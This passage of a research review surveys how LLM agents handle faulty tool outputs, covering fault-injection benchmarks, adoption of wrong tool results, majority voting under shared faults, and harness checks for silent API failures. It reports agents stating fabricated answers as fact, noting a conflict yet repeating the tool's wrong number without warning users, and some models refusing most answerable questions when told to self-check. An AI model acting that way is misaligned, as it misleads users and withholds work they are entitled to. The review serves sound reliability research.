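The researchers chose in advance where each fault would occur and what the tool would return, so every model received the same faulty response. Where several tools could do the same job, they applied the fault to whichever one the agent tried first and left the others working. An agent therefore couldn't avoid the fault through its first choice of tool, but it could recover by switching to another. A transient fault affected only the first call, while a persistent one affected every call to that tool.

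Nine models ran the tasks, first with a standard prompt and then with a warning that tools might fail or return unexpected data. The table gives the success rates for two of the models.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – | 71% | – |
| Loud, transient | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Loud, persistent | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
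| Silent, transient | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Silent, persistent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

With the warning, Claude performed almost as well under loud transient faults as it did without faults. Silent faults remained much harder, even though Zhu and colleagues had deliberately made them obvious, such as a negative price or the weather in Tokyo in reply to a question about Beijing. The catalogue bug's figure of 4,812 for a library's Portuguese records is far less obvious, so agents might do even worse on it. But these models all date from before mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

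Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, report a similar weakness. They ran five agents through 120 scenarios with faults. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Agents usually failed by confidently using wrong tool results, and rarely by crashing.

### Success when there is no other tool

A quarter of ToolMaze's tasks follow a single chain with no alternative tools. If a tool in the chain fails persistently, the agent can't complete the task, so Zhu and colleagues count the run as a success if the agent stops and reports the problem. The standard prompt tells agents to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention stopping. The warning tells them to stop and report when no approach works, so it reveals what counts as success in the test as well as raising their suspicion.

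For Gemini under loud persistent faults, this accounts for the entire improvement. Its successes rose from 9 to 60 on the 100 single-chain tasks and went from 111 to 110 on the other 300. Under silent persistent faults, about half of Gemini's gain came from single-chain tasks. The warning did more than that for Claude. Only 9 of its 77 extra successes under silent persistent faults came from single-chain tasks, and in the other 68 it found a way around the corrupted tool.

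### Model size and agent framework

A more capable model isn't necessarily much better at recovering from tool faults. Across the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-percentage-point increase in success on fault-free tasks, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery from faults.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, compared the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss in three agent frameworks, which supply the harness. To get a realistic mix of faults, they used problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. About 91% of the faults in this mix were persistent. The true share is probably lower, since people are more likely to report bugs they can reproduce.

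The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Under faults, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs and the smaller model completed 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The data don't rule out a modest benefit from size.

The framework appeared to matter more. Scores fell by about 4.3 points with LangChain. Compared with LangChain, they fell by 0.9 points more with the framework from the benchmark MCP-Bench and 0.8 points more with OpenAI's Agents SDK. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The differences are barely distinguishable from zero, and MCP-Bench agents encountered more faults because they made more tool calls.

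Agents' behaviour after a fault also differed by framework. MCP-Bench agents tried another tool 68% of the time, while agents in the other two frameworks more often stopped using tools and wrote an answer. Switching could rarely help, because a persistent fault affected every later call in the run, whichever tool the agent chose. The results therefore show how agents cope when the whole execution layer is broken, but provide little evidence about whether they can work around a single broken tool.

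Iannillo and colleagues read the larger model's reasoning in the MCP-Bench framework and found no case in which it worked out whether a fault was persistent. The model usually treated the parameters in its tool calls as the likely cause, and either varied them or tried a similar tool. At most, it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

### Why the studies disagree about prompts

A warning helped in the calculator experiment and in ToolMaze, but Kraishan found no benefit from asking agents to briefly check after every call whether the result was what they expected. In a test with the two Claude models, agents noticed 60.6% of silent faults without this instruction and 59.6% with it, and recovery didn't change either.

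Different wording can't be the whole explanation, because Woo and colleagues tried the same guidance on both benchmarks. Their software detects error messages, classifies them, and adds a note recommending a next step. On ToolMaze's loud faults, it raised success rates by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks, success rates fell by 1.1 points for small models and rose by 0.5 for larger ones.

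One likely reason is that Kraishan's agents had less room to improve. They already noticed over 90% of loud faults, and most faults barely affected their final state. In ToolMaze, by contrast, the small model Qwen3-8B passed only 3% of tasks with a loud transient fault without the notes and 43% with them. Woo and colleagues add that Kraishan measures the final state of a long task, and correcting one step may not change that state.

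Whether an agent notices a silent fault depends partly on whether it has anything to check the result against. A model can redo a sum or recognise that a negative price is absurd, but a number that is off by 30% may look normal. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent values, confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. They didn't fall when the tool returned partial data, because the agents hadn't realised that anything was missing. Kraishan suggests another difference between the studies' settings, as the calculator models judged a single output, whereas agents in the middle of a task also have a plan to carry out.

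Specific information seems to help more than a general call for caution. When Woo and colleagues based their guidance to agents on each injected fault's actual type instead of their software's guess, success on ToolMaze's loud faults was another 17 to 19 points higher. In the catalogue case, a general warning wouldn't reveal that 4,812 is wrong, but an instruction to repeat the query without the language condition might, because getting the same number would show that the condition had no effect. A harness could also run that check automatically.

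### A batch that meets the same persistent fault

These experiments give a rough idea of f, the chance that an attempt succeeds despite a faulty shared layer. Under silent persistent faults in ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 6% of the time without the warning and 25% with it. If ten attempts recovered independently at these rates, at least one would succeed 46% of the time without the warning and 95% with it.

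The 95% figure is too optimistic, because recovery is harder on some tasks than on others. With the warning, Claude's success ranged from 12% on single-chain tasks to 48% on tasks with a simple substitute tool. Using a separate rate for each of the four task types lowers the result for ten attempts to 87%. Tasks of the same type probably differ as well. In the extreme case, the same quarter of tasks would succeed every time and the rest would always fail, so ten attempts would do no better than one.

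On single-chain tasks, ToolMaze counts an honest report of failure as success. An operator would learn from ten such reports that the tool is broken, but none would contain an answer for an automatic check to accept, so f in the pass@k formula is zero for these tasks.

If nine agents each had a 25% chance of success and all the ones that failed gave the same wrong answer, taking a majority vote instead of checking the answers would give the right result only about 5% of the time.

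The agents' complaints might still reveal the fault. At Kraishan's rates, and if agents noticed independently, at least one of five would object 99% of the time when the tool returned a corrupted value, and 79% of the time when it worked correctly. The number of objections is more informative than whether anyone objected, because it would average about three with the corrupted value and between one and two with a correct one.

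## Why different agents accept the same wrong result

When several agents overlook a tool fault, a majority vote can still succeed as long as their wrong answers differ. If two of five agents find the right answer and the other three make three different mistakes, the right answer gets the most votes. But the wrong answer wins if all three repeat the number that a broken tool gave them. How reliable a vote is under a shared fault therefore depends on the adoption rate, which is how often an agent's final answer repeats the wrong content a tool gave it.

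### The same wrong value for 14 models

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured adoption rates for 14 models and three tools. They ran each tool and then altered only the part of its output that mattered for the answer. Every model received the same wrong value for a given question in every run, much as it would if all the agents shared one persistent, silent fault.

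- **Web search:** Agents answered 418 factual questions, and a language model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the results named a former chancellor.
- **Sub-agent:** Agents asked a second agent to summarise documents, and one main claim in each summary was false.
- **Code executor:** Agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Every number in the output was too large or too small by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and half of the problems also had the sign flipped.

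| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents use tools to get information the model lacks, so a high adoption rate isn't a flaw in itself. The override rate is more worrying. It is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given the altered search results.

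Agents accepted wrong answers much less often when the answers were implausible. Adoption of the wrong answer fell from 68.0% to 12.6% when the search results contained the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. It was 36.9% when they contained invented names and absurd numbers.

Agents also adopted false claims more often when they knew less about the subject. In the search test, the adoption rate was 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly. For summaries of scientific papers, it was 24.0% if the paper was older than the models' training data and 55.4% if it was newer. The highest rate, 94.7%, came from a separate test in which seven models answered questions about long documents using only a sub-agent's report that contained a false claim.

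Using different models helps more with some tools than with others. With the code executor, Muse-Glimmer-30B accepted the wrong number 4.9% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4%, the lowest and highest rates, so a mixed group would include some agents that usually reject it. With web search, even the most resistant model, Gemini-3.7-flash, accepted the wrong answer 41.1% of the time, and Muse-Glimmer-30B accepted it 67.7%.

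Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four frontier models, using 90 of the questions. Adoption rates were 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6. Override rates were between 33% and 40%. These rates cover only the runs in which the wrong value reached the agent. That happened in all of Grok's runs but only 60% of Sonnet's, so Grok gave the planted answer in 49% of all its runs and Sonnet in about 36%. With so few questions, the differences between models could be due to chance.

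### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Agents sometimes accept a wrong result even after noticing the problem. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models in runs that ended with the wrong value. With the code executor, two Qwen models that reason at length mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs. They wrote down the correct number in 73% and 64% of them, but then gave the tool's number as their answer.

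The label "conflict" also covered remarks about rounding or formatting, so not all of these runs show suspicion. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit some doubts.

Across the search and code tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated wrong content. Most of the warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the figure was 1.5%. An agent can notice a problem and still pass on the wrong value, so detection rates like those in Kraishan's experiment overstate how often agents reject wrong values.

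Another comparison suggests that the tool setting encourages agents to accept a wrong result. Six models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the same number appeared in the user's message. The prompt for the code executor told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, which may have made them reluctant to overrule it. However, the two set-ups also differed in other ways, and the effect didn't appear with web search, where agents adopted the wrong result 75.4% of the time through the tool and 77.4% through the user's message.

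### Partial data and silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues studied less artificial wrong results. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers introduced faults such as timeouts, denied permissions and truncated data. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the rate of confident fabrication (a wrong answer stated as fact) ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the model.

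In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half the rows. The agent reported a total of 32,000 "across all rows", while the true figure was $48,750. It had added the rows it received correctly, so other agents given the same rows would also get 32,000, and a vote among them would confirm the error.

In what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or reporting a problem, and builds its answer on them. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once made up an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. This counts against another possible explanation, that agents make up an answer because many retries have failed.

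To test whether the content of the faulty result was responsible, the researchers varied what the tool returned while keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable.

The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model explained 3.8%. Most of the variation had other sources, such as chance and differences between tasks. Models still differed widely, with DeepSeek-V4 fabricating in 5.5% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. But truncated data caused the most fabrication in every model, and even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with truncated data.

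Kaynar and colleagues don't report whether the agents' wrong answers matched. Truncated data probably produce more matching errors than denied requests do, because a denied request returns no wrong number for agents to copy or add up.

### Whether stronger models defer less

Wang and Vemuri (2026) found in *When the Tool Decides* that more capable models followed a tool more closely. They had four sizes of Qwen2.5 sort research papers into 40 subjects with help from a graph neural network, a model that made its predictions from the citations between papers. The smallest Qwen model could hardly use the tool. The other models' answers matched the tool's prediction 60% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion.

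The tool also offered a score that indicated when its prediction was likely wrong. In 83% of cases, the largest model made only one call, so it read the prediction but never checked the score.

Yang and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with larger models generally adopting less of the wrong content. In the search test, adoption fell from 78.9% to 66.0% between the 12-billion and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4, and from 83.4% to 72.0% between GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. There were exceptions, such as the larger gpt-oss model, which adopted slightly more than the smaller one with the code executor (58.0% against 54.6%).

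A difference in what the two experiments counted helps reconcile their findings. Wang and Vemuri counted agreement with all of the tool's predictions, right or wrong, and following the tool was usually sensible. Depending on the group of papers, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 16% to 42% of the time without tools, while the graph network was right 30% to 71% of the time. Two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time and were less accurate than the tool as a result.

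Yang and colleagues counted only the adoption of wrong content, and their models were mostly much larger. One possible explanation is that deference first rises with model size, as models become capable enough to use a tool properly, and then falls once they have enough knowledge to contradict the tool when it is wrong. Nobody has tested this with one method across the whole range of sizes. The comparison by Iannillo and colleagues showed no clear effect of size, so it doesn't settle the question.

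### Worse off than with no tool

A faulty tool can leave agents worse off than no tool, as in the broken-calculator experiment. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received correct feedback, misleading feedback or none, with the same prompt and available actions each time. The table shows how much answers overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 100, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and the percentage of correct answers on a small calculator test.

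| Model and task | Correct feedback | No feedback | Misleading feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

For the Wikipedia questions, the misleading feedback consisted of passages from the wrong pages. With more plausible passages, which were related to the question but lacked the needed facts, Qwen scored 9.5, still less than half of its score without feedback. When only the first search was misleading, its score recovered to 39.1, so the damage came mainly from faults that persisted.

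These scores show that agents fail together under a persistent fault, but not that they give the same wrong answer. With misleading passages, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests it kept searching without finding anything useful. Several agents in that position might give different answers or none. The calculator is closer to the catalogue bug because it returned the same wrong number each time an agent entered the same expression.

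### What lowers the adoption rate

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt on six models. The most useful one was an instruction to run a substantially different check whenever a result conflicted with what the agent knew. Adoption of wrong results fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor. Accuracy when results were correct stayed about the same.

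A second instruction, to compare the result with prior knowledge, reduced adoption further for search, to 67.6%, and for the sub-agent, to 29.3%. But it also made agents reject more correct results, and their accuracy with a working search tool fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The third, which asked agents to disclose conflicts, had little effect.

In the search test, changing the query did not avoid the fault, because the researchers altered those results too. The prompt might have helped more if agents could have consulted a separate source.

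Reliability labels on the search results had a modest effect. Agents adopted wrong answers 70.3% of the time when the results were labeled "low reliability" and 74.9% when they were labeled "high". To apply such labels, a provider would need to know which results were unreliable, and it usually doesn't when a fault is silent. Further training did not help much either. The best result without a large loss of accuracy was a drop of 4.7 percentage points for one model.

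Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor instead. A second, stronger model watches the agent's steps after an error and can suggest corrections. When the agent submits an answer, code checks whether the answer's values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. If something doesn't match, the agent gets one chance to revise.

The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's advice, so these results don't show how much the checks would achieve alone. With truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, the monitor never intervened, because no error message had appeared. The code checks can't catch the revenue error either, since 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the tool returned.

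Asking the same tool twice has a similar weakness, because it works as a check only if the two responses are unlikely to contain the same error. Zhang and colleagues tested a check that accepted a search result only if two responses to the same query were similar enough. It improved Qwen's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on how often the results were corrupted, but lowered Llama's by 1.7 to 4.8 points. When the check rejected a result, the agent had to rely on its own knowledge, which was often poor.

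### A vote of five

Adoption rates allow a rough estimate of how often a shared fault decides a vote. Suppose that five agents receive the same wrong result, that each adopts it with probability a, and that any agent that doesn't adopt it gives the right answer. Suppose also that the agents decide independently once the fault has occurred. The wrong answer then wins if three, four or all five agents adopt it:

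P(wrong majority) = 10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵

For web search, a is 0.68. The three terms are 0.322, 0.342 and 0.145, so the vote is wrong 81% of the time.

| Tool | One agent wrong | Five agents, vote wrong | Nine agents, vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 81% | 87% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 32% | 27% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 24% | 18% |

Adding voters makes a vote more likely to pick whichever answer each agent is more likely to give. That is the wrong answer if the adoption rate is above one half and the right answer if it is below. At exactly one half, adding voters makes no difference.

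This also means that the same reduction in adoption can be worth more with one tool than with another. The instruction to run a different check lowers the estimated rate of wrong votes from 32% to 17% for the code executor, but only from 90% to 84% for web search. (These figures use the six models that received the instruction, whose adoption rates were higher than the average for all 14.)

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model with nine voters and a shared failure, and also assumes that the voters err independently once the failure occurs. All three assumptions in the five-agent calculation (independence, two possible answers and the same adoption rate for every question) are questionable.

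### How differences between questions change the result

The calculation treats every question as equally likely to mislead an agent, but some wrong results are much more convincing than others. If the same 68% of search questions misled every agent and the rest misled none, the vote would be wrong 68% of the time instead of 81%.

When the average adoption rate is below one half, differences between questions usually make a majority vote less useful. With the code executor, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept their sign but only 14.7% of those with a flipped sign. A vote among five agents would be wrong 62% of the time in the first group and 3% in the second, or 32% on average. Using the overall adoption rate for every question would give only 24%.

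A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single agent even when agents adopt wrong results less than half the time on average. Qwen3-235B adopted 66.4% of the wrong numbers that had the right sign and 9.3% of the others, an average of 38%. If that average applied to every problem, five runs would produce a wrong majority 28% of the time. Calculating the two groups separately raises the figure to 40%, slightly above the 38% for a single run.

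The real differences are probably larger than those between two broad groups. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between one model's repeated answers to ordinary reasoning questions. On many questions, the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. As the number of runs grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

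### Other wrong answers and shared habits

Agents that reject a tool's result don't always find the right answer. In a test with 100 arithmetic problems and strict limits on response length, Gemma-4-31B repeated a corrupted number on 28 problems but gave the correct answer on only 17. If the other agents all give different answers, the tool's number can win with two votes out of five. At the code executor's adoption rate of 35.5%, at least two of five agents adopt the wrong number 58% of the time, so the vote would fail that often in this worst case, compared with 24% in the table.

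*DIANOIA* (2026) points out that correct solutions may split a vote because different programs can solve the same task. A wrong value that reaches every agent in the same form doesn't split the vote this way.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because different models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with no shared tool involved. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. If models also tend to accept the same wrong tool results, using different models will help less than the calculation suggests.

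### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have given several real agents the same task, introduced one ordinary fault in a tool they all used, and reported how their answers combined. The experiments above measured agents one at a time. A benchmark by He and Yu is suitable for such a study, but they have not published results from real models.

The closest evidence on voting concerns deliberate manipulation. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents sharing an information feed accepted a false rumour more than half the time, whether a majority vote or a judge made the final decision.

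The data for a first estimate may already exist. Yang and colleagues gave 14 models the same wrong value for each question, ran each test three times, and plan to release records of the individual runs. Anyone could then group those runs by question, count how many agents gave the tool's answer, and compare the votes with the 81% and 24% figures.

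## Web services that answer the wrong question without an error

The catalogue bug, in which a search ignores its language condition, is a silent API failure. A web service returns status code 200, the code for success, when it has processed a request, but it may still have ignored part of that request. A high rate of successful calls can therefore hide many wrong results. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, only four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls visibly failed, but its task completion rate was much lower than its call success rate.

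### How a request loses a condition

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four versions of a request to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. All four replies had status 200 and no error message.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (left out) | 160,884 |

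The second request found nobody because the service didn't recognize the term "vice_president". The third request wrote the size range with a hyphen, but this service uses a comma, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees. The service dropped the size condition and therefore returned the same result as the request without one. An empty result might make an agent suspicious, but the third request's 160,884 looks like an ordinary answer.

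A service can also return fewer records than an agent requests. If the service sends at most 100 records at a time, an agent that requests 1,000 and counts what it receives will report 100.

Parallel agents tend to get the same wrong number because the service runs the same code each time and the agents often write the same request. Li and colleagues gave ordinary search tasks to 12 models, whose 815 tool calls contained only 44 distinct requests. Some of that overlap comes from repeating the same tasks, but different models also chose the same words. One field accepted 18 department names, but its description gave only one as an example. The models guessed other names, and all 88 attempts failed silently.

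In the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, agents tried a different value 11 times and never found any records. In 41% of these runs they told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. When the researchers listed the accepted names in the tool's schema, none of 89 attempts failed this way. A group of different models would have shared the original failure, and this small change removed it for all of them.

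### How common these faults are

Most API descriptions leave room for such mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions and found that only 15.2% had any rule a program could check, such as a list of accepted values. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

They then sent altered values to live services from 27 vendors. Leaving aside the values that a service interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule led to an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. In 110 of the 111 cases, the error came from a gateway that checks requests before they reach the vendor. The result therefore shows that such a gateway works, and says little about how carefully the vendors check requests themselves. (The authors are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway.)

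In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research services. They compared the counts each service returned with no filter, with the correct filter, and with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. Ten services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. The other five rejected the wrong names with an error.

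| Service | Count with a wrong filter name | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| Europe PMC (biomedical papers) | 291,095 | 15,436 | 19 |
| Zenodo (research data) | 110,913 | 25,549 | 4 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 2 |

The size of the error depends mostly on the question. When a service ignores its only filter, the count is 691 times too large if the filter should match one record in 691, but only double the true count if it should match half the records. The smaller errors may do more harm, since an agent is less likely to doubt them.

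Dip and colleagues also found that three services ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as an invalid date. Six of the 14 services they could test returned fewer results than requested, without an error, when the requested page size was too large. One of these six had rejected the wrong filter names, bringing the number of services with at least one silent fault to 11 of 15.

These figures count services that mishandle some plausible mistake, so they don't measure how often real calls go wrong. When Dip and colleagues gave agents correct documentation for nine of the services, the agents answered 92.1% of counting questions correctly.

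### A check that needs no correct answer

The harness can check whether a service ignored a condition by sending it related queries whose results must be consistent. Suppose a collection has 250 human samples, 60 of them from the liver, and an agent asks for the number of human liver samples.

1. The service returns 60 for the agent's query.
2. The harness asks for human samples that are not from the liver, and gets 190.
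3. It asks for all human samples, and gets 250.
4. It adds the first two counts and compares the sum with the third. Since 60 + 190 = 250, the result passes.

If the service ignores the tissue filter, all three queries return 250. The sum is then 500 instead of 250, so the check fails, although the harness never learns that the right answer is 60. In general, the test is

N(all conditions) + N(all but the last, and not the last) = N(all but the last)

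The catalogue bug would fail it too, because 4,812 + 4,812 is not 4,812.

The harness repeats the test for each condition, because testing only the last one can miss a fault. Suppose the agent asks for human liver samples that passed quality control, and the service ignores "human". It might count 90 liver samples that passed and 30 that didn't, out of 120, so the numbers would add up despite the fault. Testing "human" would reveal it, because the service would count 90 samples with the condition, 90 with its opposite and 90 with the condition removed. Each condition requires two extra queries.

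A consistent set of counts can still be wrong, and an inconsistent set can contain the right answer.

| Situation | Human liver | Human, not liver | All human | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy service | 60 | 190 | 250 | Passes |
| Tissue filter ignored | 250 | 250 | 250 | Fails |
| Every count capped at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fails |
| Every count one too high | 61 | 191 | 251 | Fails |
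| The word "not" ignored | 60 | 60 | 250 | Fails, although 60 is right |
| 10 samples have no recorded tissue | 60 | 180 | 250 | Fails, although 60 is right |
| "Liver" also matches 15 "liver-adjacent" samples | 75 | 175 | 250 | Passes, although 75 is wrong |

Dip and colleagues use the term "invariants" for properties like this one that any correct service must satisfy. Their system, SilentGuard, checks that every record in a list meets the filter and that none appears twice. It can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes, a test that exposed 26 of 28 ignored filter names. When a service publishes its parameters, SilentGuard checks each request against them before sending it and rejects any that uses an unknown parameter.

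### Warning, permission and enforcement

After a check fails, either the agent or the harness can decide what to do with the number. Dip and colleagues compared these options on 36 counting tasks about an invented catalogue of 400 records. They introduced six kinds of fault, each recurring on every call. The service returned only counts, so agents couldn't inspect the records.

- **Warning:** The agent sees the number and a note that it failed the check.
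- **Warning with permission:** The prompt also says that tools can be wrong and that the agent may answer that the count cannot be determined.
- **Withholding:** SilentGuard repeats a failed query once. If it fails again, the harness removes the number. It accepts only a final answer that passed the check, and after rejecting two others it answers that the count cannot be determined.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under faults.

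| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning with permission | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The warning alone hardly helped the open models. Adding permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With the same permission but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, since the agents had no reason to doubt a particular number.

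For the three GPT-5.6 models, which Dip and colleagues class as frontier models, withholding cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% on average. A warning was nearly enough for Sol, but it helped Terra little and Luna not at all. When the researchers told the three models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers under faults were wrong, but their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most questions.

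A second comparison tested the effects of the evidence and the decision separately. A language model judged each result with or without the harness's extra counts, and its verdict either served as advice or blocked the result.

| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Verdict blocks the result |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| The reply and the extra counts | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

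With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault. When it could only advise, the agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of the flagged runs. This fits Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that agents may write down a doubt and then repeat the tool's number.

The 1.7% error rate partly reflects the design, because the harness rejects any count that hasn't passed the check, and the check can detect most of the six faults. In some of the remaining errors, an agent found another query that passed the check but answered a different question. This happened more often in a version that left the failed number visible, where 8.8% of answers were wrong. The advantage of withholding a count over giving a warning is still informative, because both used the same check.

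### What it costs to withhold a number

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In 95.8% of runs with faults, agents said they couldn't determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault in which the service ignores "not", which can make a correct count fail. On tasks without faults, accuracy was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard.

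Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common faults are and how harmful a wrong answer is. If faults affected a quarter of tasks, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong.

SilentGuard's extra queries also increased the time for a run with a fault from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and almost tripled the amount of text used. Ten parallel agents that each check a query with three conditions would send 60 extra queries, which could exceed a rate limit. A harness that manages the whole batch could avoid most of these extra queries by checking each distinct query once.

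How the batch treats abstentions also matters. If five agents independently report the wrong count 18.2% of the time, which is the average with a warning and permission, there is a 63% chance that at least one reports a wrong number. One wrong number may be enough to win if the selection step ignores abstentions. If the wrong number needs three of the five votes, it wins only 4.5% of the time. Withholding reduces the chance of at least one wrong number to about 8%. Abstentions are also worth counting because a batch in which most agents abstain is a useful sign of a shared fault.

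Extra queries are safe only if they don't change anything. Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice left 74.4% of counts wrong because the fault recurred. On ToolMaze, sending calls twice helped with faults that affected only the first call, but it also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies problems with such actions. In one example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget, and the agent can cancel only the hotel. Unlike the catalogue service, which answered a different question, each service here did what the agent asked. The count check would not catch this error, which lies in the combination of the two bookings.

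### Faults that keep the numbers consistent

After finalising SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues wrote six more kinds of fault and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a language model. The check reduced the number of wrong results from 132 to 53. Of the other results with the check, 41 were correct and 122 were withheld. Most of the 53 errors came from a search that also matched related words, as with the "liver-adjacent" samples in the table, and the rest came from records that the service counted twice.

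The researchers also tried an automatic repair, in which the harness worked out the count another way. It did well on the original faults, with 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, it produced 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones. It marked 49 of the wrong counts as verified, which may be worse for a user than an ordinary wrong answer.

No test that relies only on a service's own replies can detect a service whose replies are all wrong in a consistent way. In a version built to keep the counts consistent, the full check caught at most 2.8% of the wrong results. The check also can't detect out-of-date records, and it can give false alarms if the data change between queries.

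The agent may also ask the wrong question. Dip and colleagues examined 60 wrong answers from real services and found that the count check would have caught only eight. In 14 cases the agent had dropped a condition, and in 38 it had written a different but self-consistent query, such as a search for plain words instead of a particular field. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car-sales service whose documentation listed only "used or new". When they asked for certified pre-owned cars, the agent searched for "used" in all 23 attempts, although the service had an undocumented code for certified pre-owned.

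### Turning a silent fault into an error message

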